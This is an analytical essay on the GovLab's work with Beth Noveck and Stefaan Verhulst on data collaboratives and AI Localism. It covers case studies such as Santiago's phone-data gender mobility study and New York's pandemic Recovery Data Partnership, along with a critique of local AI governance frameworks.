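# Beth Simone Noveck, the GovLab, and its work on data collaboratives and AI Localism

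## The GovLab and its argument for reusing company data, 2012 to 2018

The Governance Lab (the GovLab) is an American research centre that studies how governments and other institutions make decisions and tries out new ways of making them. Beth Simone Noveck, a lawyer and political scientist, and Stefaan Verhulst, a scholar of communications and data policy, founded it at New York University in 2012. Two of its ideas concern who controls data and AI. A data collaborative is a partnership that uses a company's data to help solve a public problem. AI Localism, a later idea, is the governance of AI by cities, states and communities. Verhulst wrote most of the texts on both ideas with various co-authors.

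### The founders and their two universities

Before the GovLab, Noveck had been deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, where she led the Open Government Initiative and helped design data.gov, the public catalogue of US government datasets. Verhulst had taught communications law and policy at Oxford and spent more than a decade as chief of research at the Markle Foundation in New York.

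Their early plans were broad. The GovLab's *New Research Network to Study and Design Innovative Ways* (2014) announced a three-year, $5 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation, with a further gift from Google.org, to study what happens when institutions open themselves to outside participation. Noveck chaired the network and Verhulst was its chief of research. She spoke of a shift from "top-down, closed, and professional government" to something more open and decentralised. She also wanted to give officials "evidence of what works and what does not", which is a fair standard for judging the later work on data.

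The GovLab was based first at NYU's Wagner school of public service and later at its Tandon School of Engineering. In July 2021, Noveck joined Northeastern University in Boston. The following spring, with $20 million from the Burnes family, the university opened a centre to train people in solving public problems, according to *Northeastern launches the Burnes Center for Social Change*. Noveck became the centre's founding director, and the GovLab became its "partner project". The lab moved only partly, because Verhulst stayed at NYU. In September 2026, the GovLab's *Team* page listed Noveck as directing the lab from Northeastern, while Verhulst's entry still placed the lab at NYU.

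Noveck is now a professor at Northeastern and directs both the Burnes Center and the GovLab. She was previously New Jersey's chief innovation officer and then its chief AI strategist. Verhulst is a research professor at Tandon, co-founder of The Data Tank in Brussels, and editor-in-chief of the journal *Data & Policy*. Earlier in 2026 the GovLab's *Team* page also listed him as head of research and development and director of the lab's Data Program. He has run the work on data, while she writes mostly about democratic institutions, and lately about their use of AI. The *Team* page on the data collaboratives website names Verhulst as lead and Andrew Young, the GovLab's knowledge director, as co-lead. Noveck is listed in the acknowledgments with people from UNICEF, Microsoft and the United Nations.

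### What counts as a data collaborative

In July 2014 a sick traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. Nigerian agencies, universities and hospitals worked with phone companies to share data on patients and trace their contacts, and two months later Nigeria was free of the virus. *Data Collaboratives* (2015), by Verhulst and David Sangokoya, then his colleague at the GovLab, opened with this story. They wrote that much of the data that could help with public problems sits inside companies as call records, click histories, online purchases and sensor readings. They called an arrangement for using this data a data collaborative, "a new form of public-private partnership" in which companies, research institutions and government agencies exchange data to help solve public problems.

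The opening story about Lagos is vivid, but it is weak evidence. State health officials were taking their own emergency measures at the time, and the account doesn't separate the effect of the companies' data from that of ordinary contact tracing.

Data collaboratives differ from open data, which governments publish for anyone to download and use for any purpose. The partners in a data collaborative usually know one another, and often they may use the data only for one agreed purpose. Susha and Gil-Garcia, two scholars of digital government, treat this restriction as characteristic in *A Collaborative Governance Approach to Partnerships Addressing Public Problems with Private Data*. They also contrast data collaboratives with information sharing among government agencies, which mostly handle data that is already public or should be. The partners in a data collaborative contribute private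 data to a specific effort and do not merge everything they have into a permanent system.

The GovLab texts cited here give no strict test for distinguishing a data collaborative from an ordinary contract to buy data. The term suggests that the company takes some part in working on the problem, and does more than, say, sell a city a file of traffic counts. But payment doesn't rule a case in or out, because the GovLab lists selling data among companies' reasons for joining. The wording of the definition has also varied. *An Introduction to Data Collaboratives*, by Verhulst, Young and Srinivasan, quotes it as a form of collaboration "beyond the public-private partnership model" and attributes that version to Verhulst alone, under the date of the April 2015 essay.

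### Noveck's version of the argument

Noveck made her own case in *Data Collaboratives*, published in Forbes in 2015. She pointed out that more than a million government datasets were by then free to download, yet much of the data on the environment, disease and people's bodies remained in private hands. Phones, wearable devices, cameras and cars were constantly adding to it. Companies already valued this data as a business asset, and she argued that it could do "double duty" as a social one.

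In one of her examples, water planners in California were drawing on data and tools from Intel and two University of California research centres. In Europe, several phone companies had released anonymised datasets that let researchers follow calling and commuting patterns and learn something about unemployment or mental health. LinkedIn was giving away data on the demand for IT jobs in different places, which communities could combine with open data from the US Department of Labor to target their training programmes better. The LinkedIn example shows most clearly how her idea grew out of open government, because the company's data fills a gap in what the state already publishes.

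Her conditions were that governments should give companies "strong tax incentives" to share, and that researchers should work out models of sharing that protect privacy and security and still let companies profit. The third was that foundations should pay for what she called "meta research", because opening up databases is of little use until someone has checked whether the data is any good.

The phrase "public data in private hands" in Noveck's subtitle suggests that the public owns the data, but her article doesn't argue for this. Data is not public property just because it is about the public. If the public had a claim to the data, a government could demand it, but Noveck's remedy is a tax break, which assumes that companies own the data and are free to refuse.

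### Supply, demand and the work of matching them

The GovLab's undated slide presentation *Creating Public Value by Exchanging Data* frames the argument in terms of demand and supply. It argues that public problems are growing more complex and urgent, and that the people who must deal with them need accurate and timely data they don't have. Companies could supply it, according to the slides, because they are "virtually awash with data about the public", use some of it to raise profits and let much of the rest go to waste. As evidence, the slides cite a 2009 McKinsey estimate that US companies with more than 1,000 employees each store at least 200 terabytes, and a 2007 figure of more than 500 terabytes for Walmart's records of customer purchases.

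Those numbers measure only the volume of data. Five hundred terabytes of shopping records may or may not help answer a health ministry's question, and the only way to find out is to start from the question. So most of the difficulty lies in the third step, bringing the two sides together. In *Data Collaboratives*, Verhulst, Susha and Kostura reported what workshop participants thought this would take. They wanted an inventory of the data that companies hold, a better understanding of the business models that make sharing worthwhile, and a trusted framework for responsible use. They also wanted the officials who would use the data to get better at asking questions and understanding the data's limits.

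Data collaboratives could be slow to start. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data innovation initiative, announced a contest called Data for Climate Action, with three companies committed to providing data. It planned to finish by the end of 2016 but could not launch the contest until March 2017, by which time nine companies had contributed data such as call records, retail transactions and satellite images. Susha and Gil-Garcia, who reconstructed the case from documents, concluded that a pressing problem, a willing leader and partners who need one another are not enough to get a data collaborative going. It also needs funding, because donated data still costs money to prepare and analyse.

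### What the public and the companies are supposed to gain

Verhulst and colleagues name five ways in which a data collaborative can create public value. The first is situational awareness and response, which means knowing what is happening on the ground, above all in a crisis. After the April 2015 earthquake in Nepal, which killed nearly 9,000 people, the phone operator Ncell gave anonymised data to Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit that mapped where people had gone and passed the maps to relief agencies. The second is the design and delivery of public services, as when the mapping company Esri and the navigation app Waze supply governments with traffic reports from drivers. The third is knowledge creation and transfer, as when ten drug companies pool data with US health agencies to find better diagnostics and treatments. The fourth is prediction and forecasting, for which they cite Intel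 and the University of California, Santa Barbara, which use satellite images to anticipate drought. The fifth is impact assessment and evaluation, as when the market-research firm Nielsen and the World Food Programme track food insecurity through mobile phone surveys.

In early 2018, Verhulst's *Data Collaboratives can transform the way civil society organisations find solutions* presented the five kinds of value as something the GovLab's research "indicates". They are better read as a list of ways people have tried to use company data. The examples give little evidence of whether anyone benefited, or how much. The Nielsen surveys help the World Food Programme decide where to send resources, which seems closer to the first kind of value than to evaluation. On Nepal, the introduction credits the phone data with "saving hundreds if not thousands of lives", but it gives no source for the number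 and no estimate of how relief would have gone without the maps.

The introduction and the post that launched the GovLab's website in 2017 both describe a satellite project for measuring poverty, run by the company Orbital Insight with the World Bank. Both add that the technology can, in some instances, "be more accurate than U.S. census data", which a reader will take to be about poverty. The fuller quotation, which the GovLab printed in its longer slide presentation, is about software that counts cars in a shop's parking lot and predicts "the retailer's quarterly earnings" better than census data does.

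The GovLab lists six motives for companies to share data, all beginning with R. Reciprocity means getting access to other people's data in return, as the drug companies do. Research means gaining insights, and sometimes free labour, from outsiders. The Spanish bank BBVA, for example, let developers compete to build apps from its anonymised card transactions. A company may also want a better reputation, or may see sharing as a responsibility, which is how the GovLab describes Nielsen's gift of food prices to the charity Feeding America. Another motive is regulatory compliance. US law makes companies report the make-up of their workforce, and some, including Apple and Google, choose to publish the figures. The sixth motive is revenue, which Telefónica earns by selling aggregated data on phone users' movements to businesses and public bodies.

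The list is sensible, but a company's motives affect which data it shares as well as whether it shares any. A company that shares data for its reputation has little reason to release records that embarrass it, and one that shares for revenue will favour the public bodies that can pay. The GovLab states openly in its slides that partnerships are "doomed to fail" unless companies join voluntarily. Under that model, companies' interests determine which data is available, however urgently others need it.

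The GovLab describes the risks of reusing company data more carefully than the benefits. Verhulst and colleagues trace these risks from the collection of data to its use. People who leave few digital traces are missing from the data that is collected. Later, partners may use the data for a purpose far from the original one, or someone may identify the individuals in it. One safeguard is to analyze the data where it is held. In a project called OPAL, companies run ready-made code on their own systems, so outsiders never see the underlying records.

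### The collection of cases

In January 2017 the GovLab opened datacollaboratives.org, a website that grew out of projects with UNICEF and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. It offered an eight-step guide to setting up a partnership, but its main feature was a searchable collection of examples. Staff gathered dozens from around the world, and users could submit more for the GovLab to evaluate before adding them. The GovLab's *Launching DataCollaboratives.org* (2017) describes the contents as "cases where public value was created by exchanging data". In the same post, the GovLab acknowledged that there "exists little analysis of what works and why".

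By November 2018 the collection held 145 cases. The GovLab's *The Emergence of Data Collaboratives…in Numbers* (2018) broke them down by type of partnership, region and sector, called the collection the most comprehensive of its kind in the world, and proposed to draw "best practices and lessons learned" from it. The GovLab then drew on the cases for a fuller typology in *Leveraging Private Data for Public Good* (2019).

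The collection shows that such partnerships exist in many fields, and an official who wants to start one can look up how a bank or a phone company has done it. But it doesn't provide a success rate, because that requires a count of every attempt, including talks that collapsed before any data was shared. Even if all 145 partnerships created public value, the collection would look the same whether they came from 200 attempts, a success rate of nearly three in four, or from 2,000, a rate of about one in fourteen.

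The plan to extract best practices has the same problem. If most of the listed partnerships had, say, a signed agreement and an enthusiastic executive, an official couldn't tell whether these helped without knowing how many failed partnerships had them too.

There were also failed attempts at data sharing that could be examined. While Nigeria was containing its outbreak, Ebola was killing thousands of people elsewhere in West Africa, and epidemiologists wanted phone records to estimate how people moved between affected areas. Each record shows which tower handled a call, and so roughly where the caller was. The Economist's *Ebola and big data call for help*, written when at least 4,500 people had died, described these records as a tool that "lies unused". In November 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Can mobile data help fight Ebola?* reported that efforts to share them had "run into roadblocks".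 The data existed and the need was urgent, but an attempt that stalls before the data is shared creates no public value, so a collection of cases that created public value would leave it out.

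## How data collaboratives work and what they have produced, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019 the GovLab published *Leveraging Private Data for Public Good*, by Verhulst, Young, Michelle Winowatan and Andrew Zahuranec. They wanted to know which working arrangements let companies and outsiders create public value from company data. The report sorted the GovLab's collection, which by then held more than 150 cases, by how the partners handle the data, but didn't try to rank the results. They wrote that every type of data collaborative had succeeded in some places and failed in others.

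### The six models

The report sorts cases into six models by combining two levels of accessibility with three of engagement. Accessibility is who can get the data, either anyone or only partners the company has chosen. Engagement is how closely the company and the users plan the work together. The company may let users do as they like with the data, settle the questions jointly with them, or set the purpose itself and look for people to pursue it.

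| Model | Who sees the company's data | Who does the analysis | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interfaces | Anyone, usually after the company has processed it | Outside users | 20% |
| Trusted intermediaries | A third party, or users it approves | The third party or those users | 20% |
| Data pooling | The contributors, and sometimes the public | Contributors and other users of the pool | 12% |
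| Research and analysis partnerships | Partners the company has chosen | The partners, sometimes inside the company | 25% |
| Prizes and challenges | Contestants | Contestants | 8% |
| Intelligence generation | Only the company | The company | 15% |

Uber Movement was a public interface that published traffic speeds drawn from more than two billion Uber trips. City planners could look up these speeds without asking the company. Yale's Open Data Access project is an intermediary that holds clinical trial data from drug and device makers and decides which researchers may use it. Flowminder, which mapped the movement of people after the Nepal earthquake, is also an intermediary, but it analyses phone records itself and passes on only the results.

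Global Fishing Watch pools ships' tracking signals into a public map, which governments can use to spot illegal fishing. In one research partnership, the Dutch statistics office uses supermarket data for its consumer price index, a more lasting use than most in the collection. The phone company Orange ran a contest using data from Ivory Coast and Senegal, and had an outside panel check the proposals for ethical risks before anyone got access to the data. In one of the most closed arrangements, the JPMorgan Chase Institute studies the bank's own records and publishes reports on subjects such as how families manage their tax refunds. The GovLab concedes that outsiders generally can't peer-review such work.

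The boundaries are loose in places. The matrix puts prizes under open access, though Orange picked its contestants. The report excludes web scraping because outsiders collect the data from a company's website without its help, but it includes intelligence generation, which involves no outsiders. A company that writes a report about its own customers is hardly collaborating with anyone, yet such cases make up about a seventh of the collection.

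The report's checklist of further choices is probably more practical for an official planning a project. It includes whether the data is historical or live, whether it leaves the company's servers, and whether access ends on a set date. The report gives no method for weighing these choices against one another and recommends developing one. In 2023 the Inter-American Development Bank published *Facilitating Data Flows through Data Collaboratives*, a design guide by Kalkar and González Alarcón that Verhulst co-edited.

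### Phone records in Santiago

The GovLab itself took part in a project in Chile with UNICEF, the phone company Telefónica, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and researchers in Santiago and Turin. The project had a $100,000 grant from Data2X, which works to close gaps in data about women. One of the project's questions, set out in the GovLab's *Gender and Urban Mobility*, was how planners could take gender into account in transport.

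*Gender gaps in urban mobility* (Gauvin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors included Verhulst and Young, reported the results. The team started with 2.15 billion call records from May to July 2016. They kept customers who had a single line, averaged at least one call a day, had an identifiable home area and appeared in more than two places. That left 418,624 people, 51% of them women. They divided the city into 726 cells of about one square kilometre and counted the cells in which each person's phone appeared.

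Over the three months, men appeared in an average of 37.05 places and women in 28.48. The gap was proportionally larger for the places that accounted for 80% of a person's calls, with 6.92 for men and 4.79 for women. Women's radius of movement was also about 1.1 km shorter.

The team's fourth measure, Shannon entropy, shows how evenly people spread their calls across places. If p is the share of a person's calls made in one place, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the places. Someone who divides their calls equally between two places scores 0.69, and equally among four, 1.39. Women scored 0.26 lower than men on average, roughly the difference between ten equally used places and thirteen. Men made 80% of their calls from about seven places out of 37, so the paper's description of them as spreading their trips over many places "with almost equal probability" is too strong.

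Women made fewer calls than men, 4.73 a day against 5.21, which gave the researchers fewer chances to see them move. Gauvin and colleagues found in two checks that this difference doesn't explain the result. Among people who made at least three calls a day, the gap in main places grew from 2.13 to 2.73. When the researchers deleted up to half of the men's calls, women's entropy was still lower. However, the team had no data on age, and all the customers came from one operator. The filter also removed anyone who appeared in only one or two places. If more of those people were women, the study understates the gap.

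The gap was wider among poorer people, at 2.50 main places in the lowest income group against 1.66 in the highest. It was also wider in districts where women's employment lagged further behind men's and birth rates were higher. Differences in education didn't predict it, but *The GovLab Shares Insights with Data2X on New Big Data for Gender* (Blecker, 2019) quotes the GovLab as listing education among the causes.

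The finding that matters most for planners is that women who lived near a public transport stop had 0.76 more main places than women who didn't, while for men the difference was 1.39. The project's policy brief (Data2X, 2019) concludes that public transport does "not close the gap entirely", but by these figures the gap between men and women is about 0.6 of a place wider near a stop. Areas with stops differ from areas without them in other ways, so the figures don't show that stops hold women back, but they do suggest that adding stops won't be enough to close the gap.

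Telefónica replaced the phone numbers in the records with codes on its own premises. The analysis ran on the company's systems, and researchers outside Chile received only aggregate results.

The paper, the brief and the interview don't mention any transport route, stop or rule that changed because of the study. The partners had trouble reaching officials from the start. Apolitical, a news site for public servants, reported in November 2017 that Chile's elections were making it hard to find people in power to work with. Natalia Adler of UNICEF, one of the project's leaders, wanted a government advisory board and didn't expect the advocacy to be hard.

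Chile's transport ministry was already working on gender by then. The share of women among Santiago's public transport drivers rose from 0.8% in 2013 to 4.8% in July 2018, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Inclusión laboral femenina en labores de conducción del sistema de transporte publico*, and the ministry had a gender agenda for 2018 to 2022. The study can't be credited with measures that began before it had any results, but it was good research and produced a method that other cities could copy.

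### Company data in New York's pandemic

New York City had the opposite advantage, because the people who wanted the data already worked in government. In spring 2020, companies and charities were offering the city data on the pandemic's effects, and officials were arranging access one agency at a time. According to *NYC's Recovery Data Partnership*, an early account from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, each agreement took a great deal of negotiation, and data promised to one agency was hard to pass to another. The city wrote a standard contract and built a shared repository, and Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the NYC Recovery Data Partnership in July 2020.

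The data came free of charge. The NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics' *Recovery Data Partnership* page lists what each partner gave:

- Foursquare, SafeGraph and Cuebiq supplied data on foot traffic and movement.
- LinkedIn supplied a hiring rate, and the property site StreetEasy supplied weekly housing figures by neighbourhood.
- Kinsa, which makes smart thermometers, supplied rates of illness.
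- Upsolve, which helps people file for bankruptcy, supplied information on who was filing and why.
- Neighbourhood groups supplied directories of the shops and services that were still open.

An agency that wanted this data had to apply, explaining how it would use the data in the response to Covid-19 and who would work with it. Officials from the mayor's office decided on the applications, with advice from an outside panel. The GovLab classes the arrangement as a trusted intermediary. The intermediary could protect residents' privacy and sort out competing requests, but because it was part of the same city government as the users, it was less well placed to protect the companies' interests against the city's.

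Two agencies made notable use of the data. The emergency management department built a daily dashboard of the response and a weekly one that tracked recovery in areas such as housing, health care and transport. The planning department built the software that cleaned the incoming data, and its transport staff sent other agencies regular updates on movement around the city. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, the dashboards "helped inform" operations, but its account gives no example of a decision they changed.

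The failures are harder to identify. Zahuranec's *Data Collaborative Case Study*, which summarizes the GovLab's research on the partnership, mentions the limitations of the data, the difficulty of compiling complex datasets and a shortage of resources. Verhulst sat on the partnership's advisory panel, so the GovLab was not a detached observer.

Some health teams had trouble using Facebook's movement data during the pandemic. CrisisReady (2021), a group that helps officials use such data in emergencies, found that Philadelphia's team didn't use the data because it couldn't get figures for small planning districts. New York's health team had the same problem until a researcher reworked the figures to fit the city's neighbourhoods. An analyst at a Tennessee hospital told CrisisReady that his team had "ditched Facebook, pretty much straight off", because the data had no pre-pandemic baseline.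 The Recovery Data Partnership included both neighbourhood detail and pre-pandemic data in its criteria for new partners.

The Recovery Data Partnership didn't last. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists it as inactive, and the city last changed its public list of partners in September 2022, according to NYC Open Data. Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer, had hoped that it would set a precedent for sharing data in normal times, though it was reasonable to end an emergency programme after the emergency.

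### Data stewards as the remedy for one-off projects

The GovLab had anticipated this problem. A typical project begins when enthusiasts in a company and a government meet, and it ends when one of them changes jobs or the grant runs out. The 2019 report recommends that companies appoint data stewards, people or teams responsible for finding public uses for the company's data and authorized to act on them. Zahuranec and Winowatan (2019), in *New Report*, call such staff essential to keeping a collaboration going. They also want new intermediaries, which would make each deal cheaper to arrange.

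A steward would help with several of the difficulties in New York. Someone who already knows the company's data can explain what it leaves out, reuse the last contract and answer an analyst's questions. Zahuranec cites New York as evidence for the role, though the people who coordinated the work there were employed by the city. That difference probably matters, because a steward inside a company can make it easier for the company to agree but is still an employee. If the data becomes valuable or embarrassing, the steward can argue for sharing it but can be overruled. Appointing a steward is therefore a better remedy for neglect and staff turnover than for a company's unwillingness to share.

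### Goodwill, consent and the choice of problems

The most serious objection to data collaboratives is that they depend on this goodwill. A public service can't safely rely on data that a company may withdraw at any time. The GovLab's main reply is stewards and intermediaries, which make withdrawal less likely but don't give the public body any right to the data.

Reusing phone data also raises a privacy problem. People who carry a phone have agreed, at most, to let the phone company use their data to run its service, and removing their names is not the same as asking them about a new use. The 2019 report assumes that companies collected the data legitimately and ethically, so it leaves much of this problem unaddressed. The GovLab's later review of pandemic data projects addressed it more directly, finding that projects had often used detailed personal data without a social licence, meaning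 the community's informal acceptance, and that this had damaged public trust.

In the summer of 2020, the GovLab ran a Data Assembly in New York to ask people how data should be reused. It held separate online discussions for data holders and policymakers, for civil rights and advocacy groups, and for residents of the five boroughs, then turned the results into principles for responsible reuse. A few panels can show which uses people find acceptable and on what conditions, but they can't consent on behalf of millions of phone users, and a company remains free to ignore them.

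Companies also influence which problems get studied. The partners in the Santiago study chose the city partly because they had a connection with the phone operator, Daniela Paolotti of the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, told Apolitical. They also chose it for its good census data and public transport coverage. A city where women have more trouble on the buses would not have been studied if no researcher knew the phone company.

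The GovLab responded with the 100 Questions Initiative, which first tries to identify the most important questions that better access to data could answer, then looks for the data. That is the right order, but companies can still decline to help with any question on the list.

### The European alternative

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, obliges companies to give data to public bodies that can show an "exceptional need". In an emergency such as a flood or a pandemic, a public body can demand data that it can't get in time by other means, and all but the smallest companies must supply it free. Outside emergencies, the duty covers only non-personal data that a public body needs for a specific task set by law, such as producing official statistics, and the body must first try to get the data in other ways, including buying it. In November 2025, the European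 Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would limit the duty to public emergencies.

A European city in New York's position could have used rules like these to demand foot-traffic data in 2020, even if the companies objected. The rules would not have helped the Santiago study, because there was no emergency and the phone records were personal data. Voluntary sharing therefore still has to cover most of the slow, ordinary problems that the GovLab cares about, and under the Omnibus proposal it would have to cover official statistics too. Compulsion wouldn't have solved Philadelphia's problem either, because the health team there already had the data, but in units too large to use.

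### Generative AI and the "data winter"

The early case for data collaboratives was based on the idea that companies were letting useful data go to waste. Generative AI has weakened that case, because developers need enormous amounts of text, images and speech to train their models, and some will pay for it. A company that gives data away may now be giving up income. In 2019 the GovLab listed Reddit and Twitter among its examples of public interfaces, because researchers could access their posts for free. Both companies began charging for large-scale access in 2023. In 2024 Verhulst warned of a "data winter", in which data that researchers and public bodies rely on becomes harder to get.

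The GovLab now focuses more on data commons, pools of data from several sources that the contributors or users govern jointly. In 2025 it published a blueprint for building data commons for AI, and with Microsoft it ran the New Commons Challenge, a competition to fund such pools for local decision-making and humanitarian work. A data commons suits data that no large company controls, such as recordings of a language that commercial AI handles badly. The speakers can supply the recordings and set terms for their use. A commons is much less useful to a health ministry that needs phone records, because the phone company would still have to agree to contribute them.

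## AI Localism from the first essay to the 2022 report

In their data projects, New York and other cities mostly asked companies for help. In February 2020, Verhulst and Mona Sloane, a GovLab fellow, argued that cities were also starting to make rules for AI, which they called "AI localism". Project Syndicate published their essay, *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*, and The Financial Express, a newspaper in Bangladesh, reprinted it. Noveck did not co-write the essay, the 2021 framework that followed it or the 2022 report.

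### The 2020 essay

Most national AI strategies, especially China's, aimed at a competitive advantage over other countries. Verhulst and Sloane called them "essentially business plans designed to attract investment", with a national security element, and thought national governments were neglecting AI regulation. Cities were filling the gap. The essay calls New York, Toronto, Dubai and Yokohama "laboratories" and lists data collaboratives, citizen-led projects and bans on facial recognition among their experiments.

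Verhulst and Sloane expected cities to do this well because local government offers "immediacy and proximity". A city council works in a small area, so it can better understand a rule's drawbacks and whom it would protect. It can fit the rule to local conditions, see how it works and adjust it. They expected these feedback loops to make policies more effective and officials more accountable.

One of the essay's examples is Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn where the tenants' association, with help from academics and non-profit groups, blocked a plan to replace keys with facial recognition. Proximity clearly helped, since the plan concerned the tenants' own front doors. But the essay mentions no city rule or official, so the example is better evidence for local organising than for local government. The essay also presents New York's Algorithms Management and Policy Officer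 as a model for the world, although the post was only a few months old and there had been little time for feedback.

The argument is also stronger for AI that residents can see. They can complain about a camera at the door, but a family that loses a benefit because of a biased risk score may never learn that the score exists, even if they live near city hall.

Verhulst and Sloane acknowledged two dangers. Tight local networks can lead to regulatory capture, in which the people or companies being regulated gain control over the regulator. To prevent this, they wanted strict oversight and rules on conflicts of interest. Cities that act separately may also adopt incompatible rules, and this fragmentation can hold back innovation and harm the public. They proposed that local and national regulators coordinate more and manage less from the top, with a shared system for collecting lessons from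 different places. The GovLab planned a database for this purpose and launched a website in September 2020 (*Announcing AI Localism*, 2020).

A database can help a city copy a good rule, but it doesn't make different cities' rules compatible. Two councils can read each other's laws and still disagree, and under the essay's proposal no one has the power to settle the dispute. In September 2025, The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* described local initiatives as still "rarely monitored or shared across jurisdictions".

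### New Localism and privacy localism

The essay took its general idea from *The New Localism* (2017), by the public-policy scholars Bruce Katz and Jeremy Nowak. They argued that power was moving down from nations to cities, and outwards from governments to networks of companies, universities, charities and civic groups. Partisan deadlock and rising entitlement spending had left the federal government with little room to act, while cities could fit solutions to local needs, such as demolishing empty houses in Detroit or building more homes in Boston.

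Katz and Nowak thought national government must still protect civil rights and the integrity of markets, and they did not want cities to replace it. They also warned that cities had received new responsibilities without enough money or staff to carry them out. This is a serious problem for AI, because a small city may employ nobody who can examine an algorithm before the city buys it.

An important difference between AI Localism and its model is that many of the best-known local AI measures are bans, which are highly coercive and rigid. Katz and Nowak favoured "collaboration rather than coercion" and disliked rigid rules.

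The closer precedent is privacy localism, a term from Ira Rubinstein, a legal scholar at New York University. His *Privacy Localism* (2018) defined it as local control over the collection, use and disclosure of city residents' personal data. He found that cities were filling two gaps in American law. Federal and state law gave people little protection from government surveillance in public places, and privacy laws generally didn't cover local agencies' records. Seattle and New York had each passed or proposed a surveillance ordinance to close the first gap and a law on city departments' use of personal data to close the second. By then, more than fifteen cities had ordinances requiring police to publish how they intended to use surveillance equipment.

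In both of Rubinstein's case studies, the city was mainly regulating itself, which is where a city has the most control. AI Localism also includes rules for landlords, employers and insurers. A city has less authority over these groups, and they can ask a state legislature or Congress to intervene.

Rubinstein spent much of his article on this threat, known as pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides local law. He considered the states a greater danger than Congress, but thought the danger manageable, partly because federal and state privacy laws mostly set minimum standards that cities may exceed. Verhulst had read and commented on a draft of the article, and the 2020 essay cites privacy localism as a forerunner, yet its list of dangers leaves out pre-emption. That is probably the essay's biggest omission, since a state can override even a well-designed and popular local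 rule.

### The AI Localism Canvas

Verhulst, Young and Sloane turned the idea into a framework in *The AI Localism Canvas* (2021), a four-page article in a German journal of spatial planning. They wrote that scholars and local officials "lack an adequate evidence base and analytical framework", according to an excerpt on the GovLab's Living Library site. The canvas was meant to help both groups identify, categorise and assess what a city does about AI.

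It has seven categories. *AI Localism in Practice*, a December 2022 report by Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, gives examples of each from around the world. The table lists one example per category.

| Kind of measure | Case | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and rights | Montréal Declaration | After consulting about 500 residents, experts and others, a university-led project set out ten principles, such as privacy and prudence. They bind no one. |
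| Laws and policies | Buenos Aires's rules on facial recognition | The authorities that run the cameras must report their locations and technical details to a public security committee and the ombudsman. |
| Procurement | Berkeley's surveillance ordinance | City departments must show that the benefits of a surveillance technology outweigh its harms before they buy it. |
| Engagement | Mexico City's AI roadmap | The city's innovation lab held one session on hopes and risks and another with experts, then used the advice in its plan. |
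| Accountability and oversight | New York's Algorithms Management and Policy Officer | The officer writes policies and guidelines for city agencies that use algorithms. |
| Transparency | Amsterdam's and Helsinki's algorithm registers | The cities explain the algorithms they list and name someone whom residents can contact. |
| Literacy | Mississippi's computer science law | The law encourages the state education department to launch a school curriculum that includes AI. |

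The procurement category also includes Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, which the city set up in 2016. Its nine experts advise the council on buying and using surveillance technology, and help draft privacy rules with input from residents. Berkeley's ordinance requires the department that wants the technology to justify the purchase, which gives the department an incentive to play down the harms. The ordinance would therefore work well alongside a commission like Oakland's, which gives the council an independent opinion.

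The canvas is useful for finding gaps. An official can quickly see, for example, that a city has a declaration of principles but no procurement rules. It is less useful for judging a measure, because it gives a declaration that anyone can ignore the same place as an ordinance that can stop a purchase. Verhulst later described the idea more modestly in *AI Localism* (Marcucci, González Alarcón and Verhulst, 2025), which calls it "a descriptive framework".

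The definition of "local" also broadened. In 2020 the GovLab defined AI Localism as action within "a city or community". Its *What does AI Localism look like in action?* (2022), a blog series by Uma Kalkar, Sara Marcucci, Salwa Mansuri and Verhulst that grew into the report, changed this to a city or "regional state". The report accordingly includes Colorado's 2021 law against insurers' discriminatory use of data and algorithms. Colorado has more people than Norway, so any advantage a city council gets from proximity may not extend to the state. The report even cites CLAIRE, a pan-European network of AI laboratories, as an example of drawing on local expertise.

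### Ten lessons for cities

The report ends with ten lessons, two of which are about direction. One is that a city should start from a clear set of principles, as London did with its charter for emerging technology. The other is that it should make governance part of its AI strategy, as Barcelona did in 2021, so that responsible use doesn't become the job of one isolated office.

Three are about how cities should involve people. Public engagement can earn a social licence for the use of AI. Teaching residents about AI makes that engagement meaningful, since people can't say much about a system they don't understand. Cities should also draw on the experts they already have, for example by supporting research centres.

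Another four concern control. Marcucci and colleagues want cities to find new ways of being transparent, set up real oversight, pass binding laws and use their buying power to reward responsible AI companies. They write that principles "are only as good as they are implemented or enforced".

The remaining lesson, the ninth, is to establish data collaboratives, which connects the GovLab's two lines of work. The reasoning is that data asymmetries, in which some people hold useful data and others need it, underlie wider social and economic inequalities, so cities should look for possible partners and match those who have data with those who could use it. The only example is the Amsterdam Data Exchange, a system for sharing data securely to work on local problems.

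A city needs data to govern AI. It can't tell whether a delivery app or a tenant-screening tool treats some neighbourhoods worse unless it has information held by the company behind it. But this connection is missing from the ninth lesson, and a data collaborative would be a poor way to get the data, because collaboratives depend on the company's goodwill. A collaborative could also make regulatory capture more likely, since a transport department that relies on free data from a company risks losing it when the council proposes to regulate that company.

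Seven of the ten lessons restate the seven categories of the canvas as advice. "Transparency" becomes "innovate in how transparency is provided", and "procurement" becomes "use procurement to shape responsible AI markets". So most of the lessons were already in the framework before the examples were added. The advice is sensible, but it isn't based on comparing cities that followed it with cities that didn't.

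### Whether cities are faster and more effective

According to the report, research shows that cities and states govern AI at a "quicker, more direct, and more impactful level" than national governments. The report attributes this to "immediacy and proximity", a phrase quoted from the 2020 essay, which argued for the idea but didn't measure anything.

There is some evidence that local regulation is "quicker". San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. The European Commission proposed its AI Act almost two years later, and the Act was still a proposal when the report came out. But cities may be faster mainly because they take on smaller jobs. San Francisco only had to stop its own departments from using the technology, while the European Union was writing rules for companies across all its member states.

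Some of the report's examples weren't law. For California, Vermont and Washington state, it cites bills that legislators had only introduced, and for New York City, a proposal to guarantee tenants a traditional key. The report also says that the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act "has placed bans" on companies in Seattle, but the page it links to is about a bill that the attorney general of Washington, D.C., had introduced.

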